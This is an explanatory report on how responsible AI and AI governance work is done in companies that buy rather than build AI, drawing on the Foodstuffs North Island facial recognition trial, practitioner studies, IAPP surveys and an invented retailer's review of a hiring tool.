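# What Responsible AI Practitioners Do in Companies That Do Not Make AI

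## What responsible AI work is and how it has been studied

Responsible AI is the effort to keep AI systems fair, safe, private, explainable and accountable. Researchers also use "AI ethics" and "trustworthy AI" to mean much the same thing. Technology companies took up the work in earnest around 2018, and banks, insurers, retailers, hospitals and staffing firms now do it as well. These are ordinary companies, meaning that their main business is neither making AI models nor selling software, and they buy most of the AI they use. A responsible AI practitioner is any employee who does this work as all or part of their job, whatever their title.

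Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket group that is the franchisor of more than 300 stores, shows what the duties can involve. Between February and September 2024 it tried live face recognition in 25 stores to spot people who had attacked staff, stolen expensive goods or ignored a ban. Cameras capture the face of everyone who walks in. Imagus, software from the Australian company Vix Vizion, turns each image into a digital template and compares it with the store's own watchlist of previous offenders. The system alerts staff if there is a match and otherwise deletes the image within 60 seconds.

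Someone at Foodstuffs North Island had to decide whether using facial recognition in its stores was acceptable and on what terms. The company's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) records the answers. It considers whether something less intrusive would work, and notes that the stores had tried more guards, new layouts and fog cannons. Offenders stay on the watchlist for up to two years and accomplices for three months, and staff may not enrol anyone under 18. Two trained employees must agree that a match is right before anyone acts on it. Other rules cover how to treat a shopper whom staff have wrongly identified, and require the company to review the whole arrangement at least once a year.

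The company also raised the match threshold from 90% to 93%, a little above the 92.5% that the privacy regulator had recommended. The threshold applies to the software's own matching score and is a poor guide to how many alerts will be correct. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Inquiry into Foodstuffs North Island trial use of facial recognition technology* (2025) reports that during the trial, when the threshold was lower, the system made about 226 million scans and raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%. A higher threshold should mean fewer false alerts but more missed offenders. Weighing the two is a judgement about shoppers and staff that the vendor cannot make for the store.

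The commissioner found the trial lawful, largely because of the safeguards. But Vix Vizion had developed the software overseas without training data for New Zealand's population, a problem nobody at Foodstuffs could fix. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) therefore could not rule out bias against Māori and Pacific people, and called for human checks to catch any that remained. Those checks can also fail. RNZ's *Privacy commissioner inquiry finds supermarket facial recognition tech's use is justified* (2025) reported that nine shoppers were misidentified, all through human error, and that staff asked two of them to leave. In *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Sagen, a critic of the trial, counted 117 alerts out of 1,736 in which verification may have failed. According to New Zealand Security Magazine's *Supermarket trial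 of FRT* (2025), the commissioner also wanted the company to monitor how skin tone affected the software's accuracy and store staff's responses. This monitoring is also responsible AI work, and a retailer can do it without access to the model's internals.

### Providers, deployers and neighbouring fields

Vix Vizion is the provider and the supermarkets are deployers, to use terms from the European Union's AI Act, which is not New Zealand law. Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) raises the question of how much control over outsourced development makes the customer a provider. A bank that pays a contractor to build a credit-scoring model, and then runs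 it under the bank's name, could be both.

Companies usually call this work AI governance. Strictly, the term means the policies, reviews, records and decision rights through which an organisation directs its use of AI. At Foodstuffs, the two-person rule and the yearly review are governance. Whether staff wrongly stop Māori shoppers more often than other shoppers is a responsible AI question, and the company would use governance to find out and respond.

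Alignment research is technical research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, and on detecting when they do not. Researchers usually work on the model itself, studying how to train it and how to tell what it has learned. A supermarket that uses the facial recognition system Imagus cannot retrain it, so its staff work on the model's settings and on the people and rules around it.

### A review of 161 studies

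Researchers have mostly studied responsible AI practitioners by asking them about their work. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest summary, covering 161 peer-reviewed studies of people working on AI in industry. An earlier review, *Insights into suggested Responsible AI (RAI) practices in real-world settings*, drew on 45 studies.

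Deng and colleagues began with 45 papers they already knew. They searched four computer science databases by keyword, looked at the first 300 results per query in broader databases such as PubMed and Web of Science, and then followed citations forwards and backwards until they found nothing new. The search ended in August 2025. They included studies that gathered evidence from industry practitioners about AI specifically, and excluded papers that only tested a tool or looked solely at public-sector developers, academics or end users. The earliest of the 161 included papers dates from 2019, and 107 appeared in 2023 or later.

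Interviews are by far the most common method, used in 106 of the papers, followed by surveys in 28 and workshops in 26. Some papers used more than one method. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which the researcher watches and questions people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The literature therefore contains many accounts of what practitioners find difficult but very little evidence on whether any particular remedy helps. A typical interview study had about 27 participants, but this figure should be treated with caution because the standard deviation reported with it, almost 26, is impossible for the stated range of 12 to 55.

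Overall, the papers report that awareness of responsible AI has grown, dedicated roles have become more common, and more practitioners use tools and guidelines designed for it. Training and organisational support have lagged behind. More than 120 of the papers report that even people with responsible AI duties often lack the expertise to carry them out.

The lag is better established than the growth, since many studies report it. The growth is mostly inferred by comparing later studies with earlier ones that asked different people. Recruitment could explain part of it, because by 2024 researchers could find people with responsible AI in their job description, who would naturally describe more process than the developers in a 2019 sample. Emmanuelle Vaast, whose work Deng and colleagues cite, avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners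 described a broad shift towards taking AI ethics seriously. The growth is probably real, but nobody has measured its size.

For companies that do not make AI, the gaps in coverage matter more than the totals. Most of the studies concern predictive models, such as those that score loan applicants or flag transactions, and few look specifically at generative AI. Researchers have mostly talked to machine learning engineers, responsible AI specialists and designers who study users, and seldom to the lawyers, compliance officers and procurement staff who are likely to handle AI that a company buys. Only nine papers include participants from Asia. The review gives two conflicting figures for the share of studies with American participants, and the link to the database that might show which is right is redacted. Its published totals also do not separate companies that make AI from companies that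 buy it.

Five of the nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had already published studies that met the review's criteria, so they are partly summarising their own work. Microsoft sells AI and created Fairlearn, one of the fairness toolkits that the review discusses. These ties to Microsoft do not seem to have softened its criticism of industry, which covers under-resourced teams and box-ticking at length. They may have affected which questions looked important, because people who build models and tools tend to notice problems with building models and using tools.

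### What each kind of evidence can show

Interviews are good for learning how people understand their job, including which steps they take, where they get stuck and whom they have to persuade. They cannot show how common any of this is, and they rely on people describing their own conduct accurately. Anonymity can also limit what readers learn about where participants work. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) draws on interviews with 14 people between October 2025 and February 2026, several of whom worked on technology for organisations that fight human trafficking. Because the field is small, the researchers protected participants by describing employers and job titles only in general terms, such as "private sector". This gives readers little basis for judging whether a finding applies to an insurer, for example.

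Recruitment can also skew a sample towards people who build software. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) combined an online survey with interviews of 56 to 81 minutes. The recruitment system had no filter for AI practitioners, so the researchers selected people with experience such as coding, interface design and A/B testing (comparing two versions of a product on live users), then screened them for AI experience. This is a sensible way to find developers, but it would probably miss others who do responsible AI work, such as a lawyer who negotiates a contract for a hiring tool.

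Watching people at work can reveal things they would not think to mention. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025) began as an effort to improve a technology organisation's templates, checklists and audits. The researchers sat in on governance and project meetings and held follow-up conversations. They found that many practitioners felt little connection to the process and resisted taking part, a larger problem that better templates would not have done much to solve. An interview study about templates might well have produced a list of improvements to them instead. But observation takes a long time, needs a willing host, and usually covers one organisation.

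Professional associations can reach the legal, privacy and compliance staff whom academics have mostly missed, and in larger numbers. In spring 2024 the IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, surveyed more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories. It published the results with Credo AI, a company that sells AI governance software, in the *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025). Of the organisations in the survey, 77% were working on AI governance. I would not read that as a share of all companies, because a company with nobody working on AI governance is unlikely to have anyone answering an IAPP survey. The report's seven company case studies cover ordinary companies, such as the staffing firm Randstad, as well as IBM and Cohere, which make AI.

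The survey's measure of success, whether respondents were confident of complying with the EU AI Act, is also weak. Overall, 52% were at least somewhat confident, compared with 67% where the privacy department led the work and 36% where the IT department did. The IAPP concluded that privacy departments were better candidates to lead than IT. But in spring 2024 the Act's obligations had not yet begun to apply, so the IAPP could not check respondents' confidence against actual compliance. IT staff may have had a clearer view of what could go wrong. The IAPP, as an association of privacy professionals, also has some interest in the answer. The report uses tests of statistical significance throughout, but they do not help with either problem.

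The IAPP's 2025 report is also dated, because its 2024 survey describes companies as they were more than two years ago. The IAPP has since surveyed nearly 600 people for *Navigate* (2026), but it asked them to choose their top three risks from a list of 22, which shows what worries them and not what their companies do. Such bodies normally survey their own communities, as ISACA (2026), an association for technology audit and security staff, did with more than 1,800 privacy professionals.

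Surveys by vendors deserve the least weight. Transcend, which sells privacy and compliance software, surveyed visitors to its conference booth for *We asked privacy leaders about AI at the IAPP Global Summit* (2026) and concluded that governance was lagging behind AI use. That may be true, but the respondents were interested enough in such software to stop at the booth, and the conclusion helps Transcend sell its products. A survey like this can show what buyers and sellers are currently talking about, but its percentages should not be generalized beyond the respondents.

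Company documents and regulators' inquiries fill some of the gaps. The Foodstuffs assessment records what the company commits to do in far more detail than an interview would, but it cannot show whether staff in a busy store follow the rules. The commissioner's inquiry had access to the trial's figures on scans and alerts. Such cases are few, and a company that publishes its assessment is probably more careful than most.

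### From technology firms to banks and shops

A company that buys AI may be unable to fix a fairness problem by examining the training data, retraining the model or delaying the launch, as engineers at a technology firm often can. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines this position in the public sector, where vendors control the systems and contracts limit what agencies can do about fairness. It also describes how AI features arrive through subscriptions or cheap purchases that never trigger a review. Applying the study to a retailer is an extrapolation, but a retailer depends on its vendor in much the same way. Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* lists four common barriers: the splitting of work along a supply chain, the belief that technology is neutral, lack of power to act, and organisational culture.

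Responsible AI reviewers also face different pressures. At a company that sells AI, a reviewer who objects may delay the product that the company depends on for revenue. At a hospital, the same objection might only mean choosing another supplier or going without the product. I suspect this makes it easier to say no before a purchase and harder to change anything afterwards, though the studies in the review do not test that guess.

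Some findings should carry over better. Lack of time and training is not unique to software firms, nor is the difficulty engineers and lawyers have in understanding each other. A bank may even have an advantage over a start-up in winning support for the work. Deng and colleagues report that pointing to regulatory risk is especially effective in organisations with established legal and compliance departments, which banks have long had.

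## Who does the work and where they sit in the company

Most companies add responsible AI to the duties of an existing department. Gu, who heads information security in China for the consumer health company Haleon, writes in *The CISO's new privacy mandate in enterprise AI governance* that this often starts with a practical request. A commercial team asks about an AI tool to summarise customer feedback, or lawyers ask about one to review contracts faster. The question soon becomes what data employees will put into the tool. Privacy and security staff have answered such questions about other software for years, so they are the obvious people to ask.

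The IAPP's spring 2024 survey gives the fullest figures on which department has primary responsibility for AI governance. Privacy and legal and compliance led at 22% of organisations each, followed by IT at 17%, data governance at 10%, ethics and compliance at 6% and security at 5%. Nobody named marketing or human resources. Very few organisations had a stand-alone AI governance department.

These figures probably overstate the role of privacy departments. The IAPP draws its respondents largely from the privacy profession, so a company where IT or risk staff do all of this work is less likely to appear. Its co-publisher, Credo AI, also sells software to the kind of department the report describes. The advertising trade publication AdExchanger reported that privacy departments had the main responsibility at 67% of companies, but that figure seems to be the share of respondents at privacy-led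 organisations who felt confident of complying with the EU AI Act.

Privacy staff have taken on a lot of extra work. Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer (2024) found in *Privacy Governance Report 2024* that over 80% of privacy professionals had at least one responsibility beyond their privacy job. In an earlier IAPP survey, from 2023, 57% of privacy functions had taken on AI governance duties, compared with 59% in 2024. The 2023 survey also found that 60% of organisations either had a dedicated AI governance function or would probably set one up within 12 months. Since stand-alone departments were still rare a year later, either many of those plans were not carried out or "function" often meant a few people inside another department.

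The closest to a newer edition is Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde's *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025* (2025), which covers digital governance as a whole, including privacy, cybersecurity and online safety. The IAPP surveyed more than 600 of its members for it between April and June 2025. Captain Compliance, a compliance vendor, reports in *IAPP's 2025 Organizational Digital Governance Report* that 68% of organisations had brought AI into their governance framework, compared with 81% for privacy. New job titles such as "Chief Privacy and Trust Officer" were also appearing. These findings are consistent with organisations adding AI to existing arrangements, but they do not update the 2024 figures on which department leads.

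### How Randstad's lawyers got the job

In one of the IAPP's case studies, the joint legal and data protection department at Randstad, a staffing firm, noticed in 2018 that more advanced analytics and machine learning might have legal implications, and brought in the IT department. The two departments wrote a first set of AI principles in 2019, which was early for a company outside the technology industry. Their concern was reasonable, because the EU AI Act now classes AI used to recruit or select workers as high-risk.

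Randstad still has no independent AI governance department. It freed some employees to take on specific AI roles and later hired others with skills it lacked. This core group handles the daily work from within legal and data protection and works closely with the company's data ethics staff. A steering committee makes the main decisions about AI use, confirms changes to the AI policy, and looks closely at uses that cross borders, where the law and people's expectations about hiring may differ. A separate Data Ethics Advisory Board takes up ethical questions on its own initiative or when the committee asks. Randstad thinks having two bodies lets each concentrate on its own task and decide quickly.

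The IAPP concludes that the first department to raise the issue at Randstad became responsible for it. But the same report mentions that the programme used to be more focused in IT and drifted towards privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left, so that departure evidently also helped the lawyers gain responsibility. Randstad supplied the account itself, and it gives much more information about committees than about whether the programme helped any job applicants.

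Mastercard's programme also grew out of privacy work. Its privacy and data strategy teams had prepared together for the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in 2022, after almost five years of close cooperation, the company combined them in a central AI governance programme. IBM, which does make AI, gave AI governance to its chief privacy office, which it eventually renamed the Office of Privacy and Responsible Technology. The GDPR probably explains much of this pattern, because by the time AI became a concern, privacy departments already had staff, forms and regular contact with every team that handled personal data.

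### What the choice of department changes

The department that leads AI governance affects who hears about problems. In the IAPP's sample, the most senior person working on AI governance ultimately reported to the general counsel or head of legal at 23% of organisations, to the chief executive at 17% and to the chief information officer, who runs IT, at 14%. Where legal and compliance led the work, 56% reported to the general counsel and 3% to the chief information officer. Where IT led, 43% reported to the chief information officer and 2% to the general counsel. A reviewer on an IT-led team who has doubts about a hiring tool may therefore have to raise them with the executive whose department wants to install it.

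Each department also brings its own habits to reviewing AI. Privacy staff tend to add questions about AI to the assessments they already use for personal data. This can work well for a system like the one at Foodstuffs North Island, whose privacy impact assessment also covered mistaken matches and the treatment of shoppers. It may work less well for a customer service chatbot that misstates the refund policy, which can cost customers money without misusing personal data. No study in the IAPP's report compares which problems different departments catch.

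The report claims that IT is a poor place to put the work. It says that IT-led organisations "overwhelmingly" lacked a clear mandate for AI governance, but the share works out at a little over half, assuming that the same people answered both questions. Of all respondents, 44% reported lacking a clear mandate. IT-led organisations made up 21% of that group and 17% of the whole sample.

A likely reason for the difference is that IT may have had the job at many companies because nobody had yet thought about who should do it. IT led the work at 28% of organisations that were not using AI, but at only 10% to 13% of those using it for purposes such as data analysis or dealing with customers. If IT did get the work by default, that would explain the unclear mandates and perhaps some of the low confidence about the EU AI Act, and moving the work to the privacy department would not by itself fix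 either.

Company size further complicates the comparison. Organisations where ethics and compliance led had 43,460 employees on average, compared with 18,091 where legal and compliance led. Of the ethics-led group, 21% were recruiting AI governance professionals, compared with 8% overall. Larger companies can afford both an ethics department and specialist staff, so the survey cannot show that one leads to the other.

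### Teams, committees and budgets

Respondents to the IAPP's survey expected to need an average of 9.8 people for AI governance over the following year. Most (78%) said one to ten, and 13% said 11 to 20. The report interprets these numbers inconsistently, in one place as everyone an organisation would need to assign to the work and in another as additional staff. Based on the second reading, it concludes that only 10 of 671 organisations had enough people. The first reading is more plausible, since only 8% were recruiting AI governance professionals at the time. Even then, the total could include a lawyer who spends one afternoon a week on AI, so a team of nine may amount to far fewer full-time jobs.

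The most senior person doing the work was a member of the top executive team at 11% of organisations and an executive vice president at 13%. More often it was a senior vice president, vice president or director, each at just under a fifth of organisations. At smaller companies, this person was more likely to report to the chief executive or chief financial officer, probably because those companies have fewer layers of management.

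Other departments usually help. More than half of respondents expected privacy, legal, security and IT to become more involved if they were not already leading. Only 24% expected this of vendor management, the staff who deal with suppliers. That is low for companies that buy most of their AI, because a contract may be their best chance to demand test results or ask for changes.

TELUS, a Canadian communications company, spreads the work more deliberately. Executives appoint a "data steward" in each area of the business, who gets special training and can help colleagues submit AI impact assessments. The Data & Trust Office also passes information to the departments through these stewards. An informal gathering of engineers, policy staff and risk specialists grew into a Responsible AI Squad, which meets monthly to look at new uses of AI. Most of these people have other jobs, so a survey of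 job titles would miss them.

Thirty-nine percent of organisations had an AI governance committee, counting committees that also discussed other topics. The share was 49% among organisations working on AI governance. The IAPP credits effective committees with reducing difficulties in developing AI and reporting on its governance. But organisations that use AI or have large governance programmes are much more likely to have a committee, and either factor could explain the reduced difficulties.

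Sixty-four percent of respondents said their budget was insufficient for the organisation's obligations and objectives, 18% said it was sufficient, and the rest were unsure. About two thirds of the programmes led by privacy, legal or IT had less than $100,000. Respondents with larger budgets were not much more satisfied until the budget passed $5 million, at which point 62% called it sufficient. These complaints alone are weak evidence, because people rarely say that their own department has too much money. But $100,000 would hardly pay for one experienced specialist, which helps explain why companies give the work to people they already employ.

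### What the job advertisements ask for

In *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, Rismani and Moon (2023) identified seven occupations among early responsible AI jobs. They analysed 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviewed 14 people who held such jobs.

| Occupation | Postings | Interviews | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical researcher | 24 | 2 | Study fairness, safety, privacy and explainability, and develop solutions |
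| Researcher in law, philosophy or social science | 14 | 3 | Assess the effects of AI systems and advise on policy |
| Data scientist | 10 | 0 | Build models and test them for fairness and transparency |
| Engineer | 8 | 0 | Build tools that other teams use to test for bias and safety |
| Manager | 7 | 5 | Bring responsible AI into products, or start a company programme |
| Policy analyst | 4 | 1 | Interpret policies, apply them and talk to regulators |
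| Director | 4 | 2 | Set the company's direction and build up its expertise |

More than half of the postings were for technical researchers, data scientists and engineers who work on the models themselves. The policy analyst role is probably closest to what a bank or retailer needs, but it was tied for the rarest in the postings. Most postings for managers listed a technical degree as preferred, but most of the managers interviewed had studied subjects such as philosophy, media studies or policy and had taught themselves about AI ethics.

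The search method partly explains the technical slant. Rismani and Moon searched job sites for terms such as "AI ethicist" and "fairness researcher", and added postings from specialist mailing lists. This would have missed a compliance officer whose duties had grown to include AI. The postings were all in English and came from companies in North America and Europe. I would treat the list as a record of what technology employers wanted before ChatGPT, not as a guide to staffing an insurer today.

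Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, the IAPP's newest analysis, covers a wider range of work. It draws on the association's surveys and on public job profiles that explicitly called for AI governance work. The profiles were collected between January and July 2026 from several regions and industries. Casovan sorted the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Many of the profiles overlapped, and product, legal, engineering and policy teams all had a part in the work. The framework does not report how many profiles fell into each type, so it does not show whether legal and risk work has overtaken technical work.

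*The AI governance confidence gap* (2026), from the compliance software company Vanta, reports one governance position for every seven jobs building AI. The ratio is less alarming than it may seem, because one reviewer can cover the work of many builders, and companies that give AI governance to their existing lawyers don't advertise a post for it.

Companies also give some of the work to outsiders. Tech Jack Solutions' careers page *Director of AI Governance* cites a 2026 analysis by Axial Search in which consulting and professional services accounted for 51% of AI governance roles. If that is roughly right, many of the people who advise ordinary companies on responsible AI work for outside firms. Rismani and Moon noted that smaller companies struggle to hire such experts and may turn to consultants and auditors instead.

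People disagree about whether this work is a new profession. SFIA, which publishes a skills framework for digital work, argues that it need not be one, because AI governance applies established skills in governance, risk, quality, ethics and compliance. The IAPP, which sells training and a certificate in AI governance, wants a recognised profession, but in *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* it also proposes retraining people from privacy, security, risk and compliance to do the work. Companies already do roughly what both suggest. Technical knowledge is the harder problem, because experience in compliance does not supply it. In the 2024 survey, 49% said that their organisation's poor understanding of AI and the technology behind it made AI governance harder.

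### Which executive is accountable

A department can do the work even when no executive is clearly accountable for it. In 2026 IANS, which sells security research and advice, and Artico Search, an executive search firm, asked 514 chief information security officers who was primarily accountable for AI governance at their companies. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports the answers by company revenue.

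| Annual revenue | Respondents | Security chief | Chief information officer | Most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% | Security chief |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% | Chief information officer |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) |

At the largest companies, chief AI officers lead by only 22% to 18%, a difference of about three companies among the 73 respondents.

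The results for small companies look odd beside the IAPP's survey, in which security led the work at only 5% of organisations. The two surveys are two years apart, and one asked about departments while the other asked about executives, which may explain some of the difference. People in each profession also probably see their own part most clearly, so a company's privacy lawyer and its security chief could honestly give different answers.

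Between 15% and 19% of the security chiefs, depending on company size, said that no single executive was accountable. (*Head of AI Security Roles Surge in Large Organizations* (Coker, 2026) gives the lower figure as 14%.) These companies may be neglecting the job, or several executives may share it, as on Randstad's steering committee. A company that names someone may still be unprepared. *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (Schellman, 2026) reports that most enterprises have a sense of who owns AI risk, but few know what happens once something goes wrong. Schellman sells AI governance services, so it has a reason to emphasise the gap.

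Boards are further behind, as only 21% of companies with revenue of $10 billion or more and 9% of smaller ones had fully set up a board committee on AI ethics or responsible AI. Between 43% and 48% had no plans for one. Large companies have moved faster on security, and 65% have a head of AI security, though most of these people also hold another leadership job. Protecting AI systems from attack is only one part of responsible AI, and it does not stop a hiring tool from discriminating.

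The number of chief AI officers seems to be rising fast. According to Tech Jack Solutions, IBM's CEO Study of May 2026 found that 76% of organisations have one, up from 26% a year earlier. Digital Journal's *The Chief AI Officer rush is an ownership question* (2026) also puts the share at three in four, and adds that the chief information officer still answers to the board for AI. Hayer's *What the CAIO wave signals for UK companies yet to follow suit* (2026) reports that nearly half of Britain's biggest companies have appointed dedicated AI leaders. A "dedicated AI leader" may not be a chief AI officer, so the British figure is hard to compare with IBM's.

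It seems unlikely that half of all organisations hired a new executive within a year. Some probably gave the title to someone who already ran data or technology, and the two samples may differ. A chief AI officer's job may also be to get the company to use more AI, with responsible use secondary or assigned to someone else. That would help explain why only 22% of security chiefs at the largest companies named a chief AI officer or head of AI as accountable for governance, even though such officers now seem common.

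## How a proposed use of AI is reviewed

A company with a full review process takes a proposed use of AI through several steps before staff may rely on it, and keeps checking it afterwards. The names and order of the steps vary between companies, and a small company may cover half of them in one meeting.

| Step | What goes in | Who acts | What comes out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| List the AI already in use | Software contracts, purchase records, answers from staff | AI governance lead, IT, procurement | A register of uses, each with a named owner |
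| Intake form | Purpose, vendor, data, people affected | The employee who wants the tool | A written request |
| Sorting by risk | The form | AI governance lead | A risk rating and a route through the review |
| Impact assessment | The form, vendor documents, views of affected people | The tool's owner and the governance lead | Possible harms, with a safeguard for each |
| Specialist review | The assessment, the vendor's test results | Privacy, security, legal and data staff | Objections and required changes |
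| Committee decision | A summary of all the above | Managers from several departments | Approval, conditional approval, refusal or a request for more work |
| Conditions and contract | The committee's conditions | Procurement, lawyers, the vendor | Signed terms and internal rules |
| Monitoring after launch | Results, complaints, notices of changes by the vendor | The tool's owner | Continued use, a correction, a new review or withdrawal |

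In an invented example, a clothing retailer with 150 shops receives 40,000 applications a year for sales jobs. Its head of recruitment wants to buy a tool that reads each applicant's CV and written answers to five questions, scores the applicant from 0 to 100, and shows shop managers a ranked list.

### From the register to the risk rating

The retailer's AI governance lead is a privacy lawyer who spends two days a week on AI. When she compiles the register, she finds that an update last spring added a "best match" ranking to the company's current recruitment software, and that some shop managers paste CVs into a chatbot. Nobody had asked permission for either. She would have missed both if she had relied on purchase records alone, as often happens at this step.

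On the intake form, the head of recruitment writes that the tool "supports" shop managers, who make the final decision. This is formally true, but a manager with 90 applicants for one job will probably read only the top ten, so the ranking in effect rejects the other 80. The person who fills in an intake form usually wants the purchase to go ahead and may know the tool only from a sales demonstration. It helps to ask how staff will use the output on a busy day, or to have someone like the data stewards at TELUS help with the form.

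The governance lead rates the request as high-risk because the tool affects who gets a job, and the EU AI Act classifies such tools the same way. A tool that drafts product descriptions might get approval the same afternoon. Sorting requests lets a few reviewers focus on those with the greatest possible harm, but the rating depends on how accurately the form describes the tool. If the lead had taken "supports" at face value, the tool might have skipped most of the review. Rating too many requests as high-risk makes the queue grow, and staff start buying tools without asking.

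In the IAPP's case studies, Mastercard screens proposed uses of AI for risk and sends the high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders, while Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, uses one risk tool for every project. Mastercard's method reserves senior leaders' time for difficult cases, but they never see a high-risk use that the screening rates too low. BCG's method should make projects easier to compare, though questions that fit every project may be too general for a particular one, such as a hiring tool. Both descriptions come from the companies themselves and explain how the process should work, so they are poor evidence of how often it catches a bad proposal.

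### The impact assessment and the people it concerns

An impact assessment is a structured written review of whom an AI use could harm, how, and what the company will do about it. The retailer's assessment lists applicants who write English as a second language, people with gaps in their employment and people with disabilities. For each group it records what could go wrong, how serious that would be, which safeguard applies and who is responsible for it. The most common failure is probably not doing an assessment. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers public information from 2,972 companies, and 72% of them did not report any kind of AI impact assessment. Some may do assessments without publishing them, so the true share without one is likely lower.

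An assessment can also fail because its writers guess what affected people would object to. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* compared official advice on involving outsiders with what happens in practice, using guidance from 29 organisations, a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems, and interviews with ten of them. Of the 29 organisations, 26 recommended involving outsiders to give affected people more say in decisions.

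Of the survey respondents, 58% had involved typical end users. Only 11% had involved people who do not use the system but are affected by it, although 32% said their system affected such people. Similarly, 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. Respondents who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve that group.

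Most consultation also came late. The most common methods were prototype tests (42%) and usability tests (41%), which companies normally run after deciding what the system is for. None of the ten interviewees had decided a system's purpose together with its users or the people it affected. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and said management cared only about possible bad press.

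The survey covered people who work on AI systems. A company that buys a finished tool gets involved even later, after the vendor has made most of the design choices. The hiring tool's end users are recruiters and shop managers. Applicants are affected by the tool, and developers tend to leave out people in their position.

The retailer has an advantage over the vendor because it knows how to reach applicants. The governance lead speaks to twelve recent applicants, including some the company rejected, and to a disability charity. They point out that the five questions have a time limit, which is hard on people who use screen readers. The vendor had not mentioned the limit. In a few hours of conversation, the governance lead learns of a problem that the head of recruitment had missed, though these conversations don't give applicants much power over the decision.

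### What the specialists ask the vendor

Next, the retailer's privacy, security, legal and data staff examine the assessment and the vendor's documents. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, asked executives about seven checks on AI suppliers that would make a sensible starting list:

- figures on performance, reliability and fairness
- how the supplier looks for risks
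- documentation of the model's limits, with instructions for use
- evidence that the system fits upcoming regulation
- service terms that provide a way to put harm right
- a contract that says who is responsible for what
- evidence that the supplier obtained its training data legally

The vendor of the hiring tool has an accuracy figure, but it comes from office jobs. The vendor refers questions about training data to the company whose language model it uses. The retailer's data analyst asks to try the tool on past applications, and the privacy officer objects to storing rejected applicants' answers for three years. Both responses are useful, but each specialist may approve one part while nobody asks whether written answers are a good way to choose someone to serve customers and fold clothes. Someone, usually the governance lead, has to consider the specialists' findings together.

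A 2023 survey by BCG found that 68% of companies made three or fewer checks on AI from outside suppliers, even though such tools were implicated in 55% of AI failures. Companies that examined these tools more thoroughly also found more failures. BCG infers that the true failure rate is much higher than the recorded one. That is plausible, but some companies may check more because they have already had failures, and BCG, as a consultancy, has an interest in the conclusion.

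One reason for the lack of checking may be that companies think it is someone else's job. In the survey by Reuel and colleagues, 88% of organisations said that the developers of the underlying models are responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. This is partly right for the hiring tool, since the retailer cannot retrain the model. But the developer does not know that shop managers will read only the top ten names.

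### Algorithm review boards

The request then goes to a committee. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how such committees work. Between July and September 2023, the researchers interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight worked at organisations that had what they call an algorithm review board, though none of the organisations used that name. Four of the eight worked in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government, which makes the study more relevant than most to companies that do not make AI.

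The eight boards differed in their membership, what they reviewed and how they made decisions. In finance, model risk officers served as part of their jobs, reviewed every algorithm in as much depth as its risk required, and decided by consensus. One health board had specialists in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical work, and needed a unanimous vote. Another consisted of clinicians who reviewed a tool only when its developers asked and had no power to make decisions. Five of the eight boards could approve or stop a project.

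Five of the boards relied on volunteers. Two interviewees said more people volunteered than the board needed, but another struggled to get timely work from members whose main jobs came first. Some boards with 12 or more members gave each review to a group of three or four. Most of the finance and health boards worked largely from documents and met only when necessary. One organisation stopped requiring all developers to present their reports in person because finding a time was too hard.

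How long a review took depended on the stakes. An interviewee in finance said that a low-risk model might be approved almost instantly, while a complex one took between two weeks and a month. In health care, reviewing a tool that works with electronic health records could take more than a year, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Seven of the 17 interviewees mentioned the complaint that governance adds bureaucracy.

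No interviewee could say how to tell whether a board was succeeding. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or overdue findings, but nobody knew what number would be good. One interviewee suggested that a strong reputation and not getting sued might serve as measures. Hadley and colleagues still conclude that boards are among the more effective forms of internal governance. Their evidence is mainly that people who had boards preferred them to alternatives such as leaving approval to one executive, and that seven of the nine people without a board thought one would be promising. These opinions support trying a board, but showing that boards prevent harm would require a measure of success. The researchers also chose to interview technical staff and not managers, so the study has little evidence on how a department that wants to buy something sees boards.

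The retailer's committee has five members, from human resources, legal, IT security, shop operations and AI governance. They read the papers before meeting for an hour. They could refuse the proposal, but they approve a three-month trial in 20 shops.

### Conditions, contract and monitoring

The committee sets three conditions. The vendor must remove the time limit, and managers may not reject anyone on the score alone. Recruiters must also read 200 low-scoring applications without seeing the scores, to find out how many good candidates the tool scored too low.

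Procurement and the lawyers now have to turn the committee's decision into contract terms. They ask for advance notice when the vendor changes the model, access to past scores, deletion of rejected applicants' answers after six months, and the right to end the contract if the trial goes badly. These terms are much easier to get before anyone signs. At the retailer, the head of recruitment has accepted a discount that expires at the end of the month, so the lawyers have nine days and little to bargain with. Seven of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed had difficulty with vendors and procurement. They said vendors had no standard way to report on responsible AI, and it was unclear who would be liable if a tool did harm.

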